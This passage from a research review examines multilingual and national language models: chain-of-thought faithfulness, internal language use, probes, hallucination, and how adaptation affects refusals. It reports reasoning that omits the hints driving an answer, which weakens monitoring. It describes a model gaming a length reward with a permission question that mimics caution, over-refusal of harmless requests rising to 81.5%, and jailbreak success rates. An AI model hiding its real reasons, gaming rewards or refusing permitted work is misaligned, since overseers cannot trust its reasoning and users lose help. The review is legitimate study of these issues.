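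Counting only genuine one-word changes reduced the trend on knowledge questions from 0.16 to 0.10, and the difference between the two kinds of question was no longer significant. That difference was much more robust when dots replaced the reasoning, a test that needs no model to edit the text. The hypothesis therefore has reasonable support, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and nobody has tested it this way on large models.

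The absence of a trend on mathematics is consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose models of similar size also showed little difference between English and other languages. In their larger models, English differed from the other languages, but those languages differed little from one another. For example, R1-Qwen-32B repeated the wrong number about as often in German (43%) as in Telugu (40%).

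### Does greater reliance mean greater openness?

Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring written reasoning may be most informative in lower-resource languages, where researchers check it least. A 2026 paper by Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring across Typologically Diverse Languages*, is much less encouraging. According to Resck and colleagues, it found that the reasoning almost never mentioned misleading hints.

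These findings come from tests that measure different things, so both can be true. Suppose a user asks a medical question in Yoruba and adds that a professor favours option B. The model writes three plausible steps that lead to B. If changing a word in the second step changes the answer, the reasoning passes the first kind of test. It still fails the hint test, because it never mentions the professor's opinion, which may be the reason the model wrote those steps. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence in English that hints affected the answer partly through the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned them.

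So a model can rely more on its written steps in one language than in another without revealing more about why it wrote them. Where the model does rely on its steps, a reader can learn which false claim led to a wrong dose, but not whether the model made that claim out of ignorance or to please the user. Detecting deception requires that distinction, and the probes for lying discussed earlier can't yet make it either.

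Asking another model to judge the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Resck and colleagues cite a study in Persian that used such a judge and found that faithfulness depended more on the dataset and model than on the language of the prompt. But a judge that only reads the text can assess whether the steps support the answer, not whether the model used them to reach it.

### English or Chinese, whatever the user speaks

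Even faithful reasoning is of little use to someone who can't read it. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to reason in particular languages. On competition maths, R1-Qwen-32B almost always reasoned in English when told to use French. When told to use Japanese for a Japanese problem, it wrote about 80% of its reasoning in Chinese and 9% in Japanese. These results concern the visible text, not any use of English in the model's middle layers.

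The language of the answer doesn't reveal the problem either. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore scores the language of the reasoning, the language of the answer and accuracy separately.

Developers can usually get a model to reason in a particular language by writing the first words of its reasoning in that language, such as the Japanese for "By request, I will start thinking in Japanese". The table shows how this affected the two largest models that Qi and colleagues tested, averaged over 11 languages including English.

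| Model and test | Reasoning in requested language | When forced | Accuracy | When forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B, school maths | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| R1-Qwen-32B, graduate science | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-Qwen-32B, competition maths | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, school maths | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, graduate science | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
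| Skywork-OR1-32B, competition maths | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |

Forcing models to reason in the language of the problem lowered accuracy only slightly on school maths, but on competition maths it removed about a third of the right answers. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, also found that accuracy fell most on problems that need long reasoning. On competition maths, R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy was 28.8% lower on average when it reasoned in the language of the problem instead of English. Its accuracy in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili was close to zero.

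Reasoning in English can also introduce errors, because the model may mistranslate the question. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) found that English reasoning was usually more accurate, and they used an automatic judge to examine the remaining errors. On school maths, the judge attributed 77% of the wrong answers to questions in low-resource languages to translation mistakes, compared with 30% in high-resource ones. A Telugu speaker who doesn't read English would be unlikely to spot such a mistake in the reasoning.

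### Training a model to reason in another language

Forcing a model to reason in the user's language works against its training, so a developer may do better to change the training. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that forcing lowered Qwen3.5-4B's scores by about 12 points on two of six tests. A version of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, was trained to reason in the user's language and did so without forcing in more than 93% of cases on every test.

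The base model's earlier training also affects how well it reasons in other languages. Barua and colleagues trained several base models on the same 20,000 English reasoning examples, then tested them on maths problems in nine other languages. When reasoning in those languages, Qwen2.5-7B kept 36% of its English accuracy and the more multilingual Qwen3-8B kept 66%. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra maths training in English and Chinese kept only 14%. Even its accuracy when reasoning in Chinese fell, from 76% to 40%.

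In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B reason only in Japanese by rewarding it for doing so. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 samples from the original model contained any Japanese. Swallow, a version of the same model with continued pretraining on Japanese, switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps.

The resulting model remained competitive with English reasoning on most English tests but did worse on Japanese versions of the science and maths tests. It also scored below Swallow on tests of Japanese everyday morality (86.7% against 88.3%) and cultural bias (85.8% against 97.9%). Jinnai suspects the training concentrated too heavily on maths and code. The loss may also depend on the language, since another study Jinnai cites moved a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss of performance.

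In 85% of cases, the Japanese reasoning began with the question of whether the model was permitted to solve the problem. Training rewarded reasoning only if it was at least 10 tokens long, and Jinnai thinks the model learned to use this question as an easy way to reach the minimum. A Japanese auditor could easily mistake the question for a sign of caution.

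## Have these findings been repeated in national models?

A few of these findings have been repeated, in a handful of models. Most of the direct evidence concerns two Japanese models, LLM-jp and Swallow, and Switzerland's Apertus. Languages share internal features in these models too, and a probe can detect Apertus's hallucinations. How strongly a model favours English internally depends on its training data, and tools designed for Llama sometimes need changes before they work on other models. There seems to be no direct test of whether a probe or autoencoder made for a base model still works after a developer trains that model further on a new language.

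### Which language appears inside Japanese models?

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models used for Japanese. Only 0.1% of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens were Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 after continued pretraining on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese. All three had 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, so size can't explain the differences between them.

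The researchers used the logit lens. Because Japanese words often take several tokens, they multiplied the tokens' probabilities to get the probability of the whole word. They tested 166 terms in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, choosing ones that Japanese and Chinese write with different characters. The models had to translate a term, repeat it, or supply it from a description.

When the answer was a Japanese word, Llama 2's middle layers gave more probability to the English equivalent, as Wendler and colleagues had found for other languages. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to both the English and Japanese words. In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese dominated, and English was almost absent when the model repeated a word or supplied it from a description.

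French and Chinese were a harder test because neither Japanese model had seen much of either language. Swallow again used both English and Japanese, but English more. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese when the answer was Chinese and English when it was French, so the model used whichever of its main languages was closer to the target. Swallow did not follow this pattern in translation, where Japanese was more probable for French answers than for Chinese ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that Swallow's training data contained French-Chinese word pairs, but they could not check this.

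The models' vocabularies differ, which weakens the comparison between them. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and splits many Japanese characters into several raw bytes, while LLM-jp has 96,867 tokens. If a layer gives each token of the correct Japanese word a probability of 50%, a two-token word scores 25% and a six-token word scores 1.6%. Some of Llama 2's apparent bias toward English may therefore come from how it splits Japanese words. Tokenization can't explain why LLM-jp switched between Japanese and English, since its vocabulary stayed the same.

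Zhong and colleagues also asked the models in Japanese which month the Japanese school year starts in. The answer is April, but Llama 2's middle layers favored "nine", for September, when American schools start. "Nine" came up at only one layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp. This is a single question, but it suggests that the main training language can affect the facts that come up inside a model as well as the words.

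A mixed internal language is not a defect in itself. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested a later model, LLM-jp-3, with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The researchers placed long passages in Japanese, Chinese or English before questions about geography and culture, and used the logit lens to measure how consistently the later layers stayed in one language. In LLM-jp-3, accuracy usually fell as consistency fell. With English questions and English passages, for example, accuracy dropped from 22% to 17% as the passages grew longer. But longer passages could reduce both without one causing the other, and in Gemma 3, accuracy on English questions fell as consistency rose slightly.

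### When do shared features form?

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied features instead of words in the 1.8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-3. They took six checkpoints (copies saved during training), from step 10 to the last step, 988,240. For each, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the middle layer, using equal amounts of Japanese and English Wikipedia. They classed a feature as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

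Early in training, most features responded to both languages, but only because they were active on seemingly random tokens. By step 10,000, more features responded to only one language, and often to a single word such as 設備 ("equipment"). Later, the share responding to both languages rose again, and these features now tracked meaning. One was active wherever a text defined a term, in either language. So a national model trained from scratch on two languages also develops shared features. Inaba and colleagues did not test whether those features affect the model's output.

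In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran a causal test on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. In their example, the model translates the word for "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian, and the researchers average its activations. They then insert the average while the model translates the word for "skirt" from Estonian into French. If the model answers *moulin*, French for "mill", the inserted activations must carry the concept without determining the output language.

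For most language pairs, the model expressed the inserted concept correctly at least as often as when it translated the word directly, even at early checkpoints. The gains were largest when the output was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, which had the least training text of the three. Some gains came from a switch to a different meaning of the word instead of better translation. The French *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and the averaged activations shifted the model's output from "avocado" to "lawyer" because most languages have separate words for the two.

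Körner and colleagues found little sign that EuroLLM learned each language separately first, which seems to contradict the result for LLM-jp. The timing of the checkpoints may explain the difference. Step 10,000 is 1% of the way through LLM-jp-3's training. If EuroLLM's 26 checkpoints are evenly spaced, the first comes after about 4% of training, so any phase of learning the languages separately could already have ended.

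EuroLLM's translation also improved in the last tenth of training, particularly for languages with less text. Körner and colleagues attribute this to the addition of texts translated between many languages, not just to and from English. If they are right, a national developer could copy the improvement cheaply. But the share of high-quality text, such as Wikipedia and books, rose from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the translated texts may not be the only cause.

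A partial repeat on Apertus 8B, with English as the output language, gave similar results. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the model's developers, found that suppressing the direction for a related high-resource language made translation worse for Galician and Afrikaans. Suppressing the Galician or Afrikaans direction had almost no effect on the related language. The link between related languages fits the evidence that grammatical directions transfer best between similar languages. Developers who change how the model handles a high-resource language should therefore check the effect on related lower-resource ones.

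### What does Apertus do when it doesn't know?

The fullest honesty results for a national model also come from Xu and colleagues, who tested Apertus with HalluLens, an English set of hallucination tests. One part has short factual questions about real things. Another has questions about things that don't exist, which the model should decline to answer.

| | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
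|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real things: wrong answer | 71.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Real things: right answer | 18.8% | 15.2% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| Real things: declined | 9.4% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Fabricated things: declined | 27.0% | 87.1% | 61.5% | 87.9% |
| "Mixed" things: declined | 18.5% | 38.2% | 15.7% | 29.0% |

Version 1.5 is much better at declining questions about fabricated things, but no better at declining questions about real things that it can't answer correctly. Of the questions about real things that the 70-billion-parameter model answered, it got 34% right in version 1.0 and 28% in version 1.5. For the smaller model, the share fell from 21% to 18%.

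This pattern resembles the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name can switch off the default refusal. Apertus declined far fewer of the "mixed" names than of the wholly fabricated ones. Mixed names combine parts of real names, so they should seem more familiar. The resemblance is only in behaviour. To show that the mechanism is the same, someone would have to find the features for known names in Apertus and switch them off.

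The language model that judged the answers wasn't the one used in the original HalluLens, so the scores aren't comparable with those published for other models. The scores also don't show how Apertus performs in German or Romansh. When the developers tested Apertus 1.5 by hand, they found one honesty problem that varied by language: in some languages, the model occasionally said that another company had made it, probably because its web training data included text written by other models.

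Adapted models are most usefully compared with their base models on the same questions. *Thomson* allows this comparison for a sovereign model that belongs to a company, Thomson Reuters, rather than a country. The large version scored 73.7% on factuality, against 76.2% for its Qwen base, while the small version scored 61.1%, against 58.8% for its base. Adaptation had no consistent effect, though the developers were adapting the models for law, tax and journalism, not for a new language.

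A national developer could make the same comparison with a test of short factual questions written in its own language, such as the Korean or Chinese version of SimpleQA. Such questions would avoid translation errors and could cover local facts. Testing the base model as well would show how much of any weakness came from the adaptation.

### The evidence model by model

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. A dash means that none of these studies gives a result, though others may have tested the same thing. The table omits models such as Singapore's SEA-LION and Poland's PLLuM because none of these studies gives results for them.

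| Model | How developers made it | Internal language and features | Signals of harm or error | Making things up and declining | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow (Japan) | Continued pretraining of Llama 2 | English and Japanese in middle layers | – | – | – |
| LLM-jp (Japan) | From scratch | Mostly Japanese for Japanese answers; shared features form during training | – | – | – |
| EuroLLM (Europe) | From scratch | Shared concepts, confirmed by a causal test | – | – | Better in English than in most languages, averaged with other models |
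| Apertus (Switzerland) | From scratch | Weaker pull towards English than in Llama 2 | Hallucination probe works after repairs | Declines fabricated names, but invents facts about real ones | – |
| Sarvam-30B (India) | From scratch | – | English harm direction close to those of five Indian languages, but with a weaker signal in them | – | – |
| ALLaM-7B (Saudi Arabia) | Adapted from Llama, according to Chavez | – | English-trained hallucination detector no better than guessing in Arabic | – | – |
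| Krikri (Greece) | Adapted from Llama 3.1 | – | Verdicts on whether a problem is solvable match a probe about half the time | Declines more problems in Greek, solvable or not | – |

The calibration column has the fewest results, although measuring it requires no access to a model's internals beyond its answer probabilities. Most of the other results rest on a single study. No model has a result in every column, so nobody yet knows, for example, whether a national model whose languages share more features is also better calibrated.

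### Do probes and autoencoders survive further training?

If a model adapted from Llama keeps Llama's features, its developer can reuse many existing tools. Tests of ordinary fine-tuning are encouraging. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) applied an autoencoder made for the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the chat version. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the prediction error by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, so the autoencoder worked almost equally well in both.

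It was not very accurate in either. An increase of 0.863 means that the model assigned the correct next token, on average, about 42% of its former probability (e^−0.863). The test text was also ordinary English web pages, on which a chat model would be expected to differ little from its base model.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents Google's collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, reports a tougher test, in which autoencoders reconstructed the 9-billion-parameter chat model's activations as it wrote 1,024 responses. Autoencoders trained on the base model did almost as well as new ones trained on the chat model. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, the base model's autoencoders could score well on reconstruction and still miss the features that fine-tuning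 added.

Probes also seem to survive light training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to play 30 characters and trained a new truth probe on each version. The new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original, so the truth direction had hardly moved. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined reasoning models made by fine-tuning a base model on a stronger model's written reasoning. Probes for harmful prompts still worked in these models even though the activations had rotated.

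Continued pretraining in a new language is a much larger change. Swallow was trained on another 100 billion tokens, equal to 5% of Llama 2's training data, and its developers added 11,176 entries to the vocabulary. An autoencoder made for Llama 2 would not have been trained on the activations for those entries. But Swallow's middle layers still lean towards English, so at least some of Llama 2's organisation remains. Results from the small models that Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned also suggest that tools for the middle layers would work better.

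A simple, direct test would be to train a truth probe on English statements in Llama 2, then apply it to both Llama 2 and Swallow in English and Japanese. If the probe failed in Swallow in both languages, the continued pretraining would have moved the truth direction for both. If it failed only on Japanese in Swallow, the training would have changed how the model handles Japanese, and the developer would need Japanese labels. Running a Llama 2 autoencoder on the same texts would show whether its features had also carried over to Swallow.

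It is also unclear whether findings about national models transfer to smaller copies of them. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre behind Apertus, announced 16 compact Apertus models in July. The Apertus developers made them by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and by quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. A probe for the full model may not fit a distilled one, which can have a different number of activations, but it should at least run on a quantized one.

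### What a model trained from scratch needs

Apertus has no base model whose tools could be reused, so its developers had to build their own. When Xu and colleagues trained hallucination probes on the 8-billion-parameter version, the probes failed at first, although the same kind worked on Llama 3.1 8B. They failed because Apertus's activations grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers, and the method was tuned for Llama's smaller ones. After the researchers rescaled the activations and used higher numerical precision, the probe reached an AUROC of 90%.

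The method transferred from Llama to Apertus, but only after someone worked out why the first attempt had failed. A team that stopped after that attempt might have wrongly reported that Apertus has no internal signal of hallucination.

Another Apertus probe detects when the model is about to start repeating itself, most reliably from layer 15 on. Users of version 1.0 had complained about this repetition in long conversations, especially when they switched languages.

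Labelled examples don't always have to come from the new model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses similarities to a fixed set of reference texts, much as *Rift* did for lies, so two models can use the same probe even if their activations have different coordinates. A probe transferred from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one had an AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 96.0% for a probe trained on the larger model. A Swiss team could try transferring a probe from Llama to Apertus in the same way, using reference texts in German or Romansh.

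van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, trained the first sparse autoencoders for Apertus. They used the Pile, a mostly English collection of text, although Apertus learned from more than 1,000 languages. The dictionary may therefore lack features that matter mainly in the smaller ones.

Van der Ben and colleagues mainly examined whether automatic labels for features are reliable. A label's score measures how well a second language model can use it to predict when the feature will be active. They repeated the scoring with different example texts from the same collection. Under three of the four scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features in one round overlapped with the ten highest in the next about as much as chance would predict, or less. Rewording the labels had much less effect. A team that used the highest-scoring features from one round to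 monitor a national model would therefore be choosing them largely by luck.

Researchers need checkpoints to find out when a behaviour arose, and may need the training data to find out why. Apertus's developers publish both, along with the final weights. The checkpoints show that the smaller version refused 3.6% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests after its first round of fine-tuning and 81.5% at the end. Most of the rise came when the developers trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers, so they know which stage to change. Outsiders could also search the training data for the text that led Apertus to name the wrong maker.

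Access to training checkpoints is rare. Before Apertus, BLOOM was the only leading multilingual model with public checkpoints, and it has between four and eight for each size. Körner and colleagues had to request EuroLLM's checkpoints. With several checkpoints, researchers can also train a single dictionary for all of them, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), and follow one feature through training. Inaba and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, so they could compare the overall mix of features but not track individual ones.

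Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. Inaba and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about an hour on two A100 chips. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports about three hours on one H100, a newer chip, for an autoencoder trained on 123 million tokens. At that rate, covering all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 96 chip-hours, or about 390 with 500 million tokens per layer, the size of the full sample in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison. The continued pretraining of Apertus 1.5 8B took roughly 270,000 chip-hours, based on the machine count and hours in its report, so even the larger estimate is only 0.14% of that.

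A team without that expertise can use a detector that needs only a model's answers, not its internals. Thoresen and Smart trained such detectors for 30 European languages, but these may flag too many correct answers in languages like Icelandic.

The scarcer resource is people who know the language and can judge what a feature or an answer means. Inaba and colleagues' six autoencoders had 196,608 features in total. A program could sort all of them by language, but a person had to judge whether a feature tracked a word or a concept, and the researchers did that for 600 features.

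## What does adapting a model to one country do to its safety?

Adapting a model often makes it easier to misuse, even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. The effect varies by model and language, and some adapted models resist misuse about as well as the models they were adapted from. The most direct evidence on national models comes from Chae and colleagues, who also tested whether these models know their own countries better than foreign models do.

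### Do national models know their countries better?

Chae and colleagues compared ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Eight count as sovereign under their definition. The other two, GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, are American models included for comparison. Each model answered 787 multiple-choice questions five times. The questions came from sources such as naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

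| Model | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 81.7% | 87.6% | 72.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2-72B (China) | 85.3% | 55.9% | 63.9% | 74.3% |
| HyperCLOVA X (South Korea) | 54.1% | 71.7% | 46.7% | 61.4% |
| Exaone 3 7.8B (South Korea) | 53.2% | 44.8% | 38.8% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B (US) | 45.9% | 37.9% | 47.1% | 62.4% |
| Typhoon 8B (Thailand) | 46.8% | 35.9% | 45.8% | 61.4% |
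| Nordic Llama 3 8B (Sweden) | 30.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 61.4% |

GPT-4o came first in every language except Chinese. It beat Naver's HyperCLOVA X by 16 points in Korean and Typhoon by 27 points in Thai.

Local training helped in some cases. Qwen2 beat GPT-4o in Chinese, and even its 7-billion-parameter version scored 85.3%. In Korean, HyperCLOVA X scored at least 14 points higher than the large French and Chinese models, and Exaone was the best of the small models. A later 32-billion-parameter Exaone scored 75.2% in Korean, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 (73.0%).

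The two models adapted from Llama 3 did no better than it on these tests. Typhoon got about three fewer of the 227 Thai questions right, and the Nordic model got about one fewer of the 101 Norwegian questions right. These differences are too small to matter, but adaptation should have improved the scores. The Nordic model also did much worse than Llama 3 in other languages. In Thai, for example, it scored 22%, compared with 47% for Llama 3.

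Fifteen native speakers, two or three per country, then rated the models' answers to questions about local customs and their continuations of passages from well-known novels. They scored each response from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. On the customs questions, Typhoon was much more fluent in Thai than Llama 3 (3.0 against 1.0), but its answers were less relevant and fitted the culture less well (3.0 against 3.5 on both). The Nordic model scored below Llama 3 on all three measures in Norwegian. HyperCLOVA X scored higher than GPT-4o on cultural fit when continuing a Korean novel, but not when answering questions about Korean customs. HyperCLOVA X and Exaone both advised a foreign guest to wear traditional dress to a Korean wedding, which guests don't usually do.

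There were only two Thai and two Norwegian raters, so small differences in these scores mean little. Still, neither kind of test supports the assumption that a model adapted to a country will understand it better.

### How easily do they give in to harmful requests?

For the safety test, Chae and colleagues gave each model ten harmful requests on topics such as crime and self-harm. They used each request in its original form and in 75 altered forms meant to get around refusals, for a total of 750 altered attempts per model. They tested nine models, including the larger Llama 3 but not GPT-4o or HyperCLOVA X.

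| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to altered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Typhoon 8B | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| Nordic Llama 3 8B | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 of 10 | 32.3% |
| Exaone 3 7.8B | 1 of 10 | 36.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 2 of 10 | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 10 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0 of 10 | 61.5% |
| Mistral 123B | 2 of 10 | 56.8% |

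Chae and colleagues contrast Llama 3 8B with models from smaller companies that operate mainly in their home countries. Those models failed on about 32% to 74% of attempts. But the models at the two ends of that range come from Alibaba and Mistral, and Alibaba is a large company. Model size doesn't explain the results either, since the larger Qwen2 failed almost twice as often as the smaller one. The simplest explanation is that Meta did more to make its model resist this kind of misuse, but the comparison can't separate the effect of a developer's effort from the effect of the languages its model was trained on.

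Typhoon and the Nordic model allow a better comparison because both derive from Llama 3 8B. Chae and colleagues write that the two models fail roughly two to three times as often as the original, but in their detailed figures the ratio is 2.2 for Typhoon and 4.5 for the Nordic model.

Even this comparison doesn't prove that adaptation weakened Llama's safeguards. Meta publishes Llama 3 both as a base model and as a chat model with safety training, and Chae and colleagues used the chat model for comparison. If a developer started from the base model and added its own instruction training, there were few safeguards to lose, and the gap shows only that the developer did less safety training than Meta. That is plausible, because Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either adapted model. The result for users is the same, but the developer would need to add safety training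 rather than preserve existing safeguards.

The test also used only one method of altering requests, on models from 2024, and its 750 variations on ten requests are weaker evidence than 750 different requests would be. The ten requests printed in the paper are in English, and the paper doesn't break down the results by language, so we can infer little from Typhoon's 34% about how the model treats a harmful request in Thai.

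### How harmless training can weaken refusals

A model usually learns to refuse harmful requests late in training, when developers adjust weights that it also uses for other tasks. If the next round of training consists only of ordinary questions with helpful answers, it can accidentally weaken refusal, and no examples in the data will correct this.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on everyday data can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.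 A second everyday dataset had a slightly smaller effect.

The damage to safety also depended on the training settings. Larger adjustments at each step generally did more damage, but repeating the data more times did not always make it worse. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training, or that being helpful may conflict with being harmless. Another possible reason is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as research cited in *SafeAnchor* (2026) found. A small change in how a model begins its replies could then undo much of that training.

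These experiments were in English. The closest test in other languages is *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), by Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues. They fine-tuned six chat models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, either in English or in one of eight translations. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the fine-tuning. Every model started with safety training and every dataset had the same content, so the study avoids the main ambiguities in comparing Typhoon with Llama 3.

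The results differed widely:

- Gemma 3 1B complied with far more harmful requests after training in any language except Irish, and its compliance often doubled.
- Gemma 3 4B, after training in Portuguese, complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, training in other languages generally made it comply less.
- Llama 3.2 3B complied more in English whatever language it had trained on, but in the training language itself it complied more in only about half the cases.
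- Qwen3 0.6B mostly complied less, possibly because the training had damaged the model.

A developer who tested Gemma 3 4B only in English could miss the safety problem and conclude that adaptation had made the model safer. General ability tests wouldn't reveal the problem either, because ability and safety often didn't change together. Measuring how far the model's activations had moved wouldn't reveal it, because small shifts were associated with more compliance in the Llama models but less in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B.

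Before fine-tuning, the models usually complied with fewer harmful requests in the other languages. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made them better at answering in those languages, which could explain some of the increase without a loss of safety training.

It is hard to know how well these results predict the effect of building a national model. Continued pretraining uses far more text, so it could do more damage, but developers usually follow it with instruction training that can include refusals. Learning a new language also seems to carry its own risk. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on new or invented languages weakened safeguards even when the data was harmless. The kind of training may matter too. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that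 fine-tuning on example answers changed some aspects of a model's alignment faster than others, while alignment was comparatively stable under reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

### Adapting a model without losing its safeguards

One remedy is to include refusals in the new training data. Qi and colleagues tested this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the Alpaca dataset, which had raised the share of responses with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples reduced it to 21.8%, but more examples soon stopped helping. The share was 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. For a national model, these examples probably also need to be in the national language, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama refused much better in lower-resource European languages after training in 12 of them.

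Another group of methods works directly on the weights. One of them, Chat Vector, suits continued pretraining, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it works. The developer trains the base model further on, say, Thai text, then adds the difference between the original English chat model and its base:

Thai chat model = Thai base model + (English chat model − English base model)

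Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the English base model and 0.58 in the chat model, so chat and safety training raised it by 0.08. If training the base model on Thai text lowers that weight to 0.47, adding 0.08 gives 0.55 for the Thai chat model. Adding each weight's change in this way transfers conversational ability without further training. It should transfer refusals too, as long as the changes from Thai training don't interfere with those that produce refusals.

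Adapting a model to a language by merging may make it less safe. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) combined language-specific base models with chat models for Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. The merged models became much better at the languages, especially Basque, and still followed instructions. But the study found that instruction-following was somewhat sensitive to merging, and it calls for methods that preserve alignment. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) addresses safety more directly, citing evidence that adding skills to a safety-trained model by simple merging makes it less safe.

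Merging can also repair a model after fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) blends a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and reports that this restores safety without extra safety data. If a weight was 0.58 before fine-tuning and 0.50 afterwards, an equal blend sets it to 0.54. The blend may also undo some of what the model learned in fine-tuning, which could be a serious loss when the model was learning a whole language.

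A third option is to train for safety separately and merge the result into the model. In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that models built this way kept refusing dangerous requests and answered far more safe ones than models given only further training.

National developers also adapt their models repeatedly, first to a language, then to government or legal work, and again for the next version. *SafeAnchor* argues that earlier methods for preserving safety address only one round of adaptation, so small losses in safety could still add up.

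### What developers report about newer models

The report on Thomson, the Thomson Reuters model, is unusually useful because it also gives safety scores for the Qwen base. It covers Snowdon too, a version of the same base that researchers realigned to different values. Higher scores are better.

| | Qwen3.5 base | Snowdon Large | Thomson Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5% | 85.3% | 97.3% |
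| Robustness | 66.7% | 42.2% | 60.3% |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9% | 78.8% | 93.4% |
| Average | 71.4% | 68.7% | 83.6% |

Thomson's average is 12 points above its base, but all of that gain comes from political neutrality, and it scored slightly lower on robustness and adversarial testing. Snowdon did much worse on both, so changing a model's values to suit an institution can weaken its resistance to misuse even while it improves the behaviour the institution cares about. The small Thomson did better than its base on robustness (56.3% against 48.7%) and equally well on adversarial testing, so a loss isn't inevitable. However, these models serve a company's professional users, and a new language might be harder to add safely than legal knowledge.

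The developers of Apertus had to supply all of its safety training themselves. The report on the first version, *Apertus* (2025), found that the models resisted plain harmful requests better than most open-weight models. But the Apertus models did worse than most other fully open models on the full HarmBench test, which includes attempts to get around refusals.

Xu and colleagues report some progress in version 1.5 of the Swiss Apertus models. On their version of HarmBench, the share of attempts to get harmful answers that succeeded fell from 35.2% to 26.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.9% to 29.1% for the larger one. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 1.6%, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 39.2%, so the Swiss models aren't unusually weak. The smaller Apertus complied with only 1.3% of plain harmful requests, compared with 31.5% of those people had written to get around refusals.

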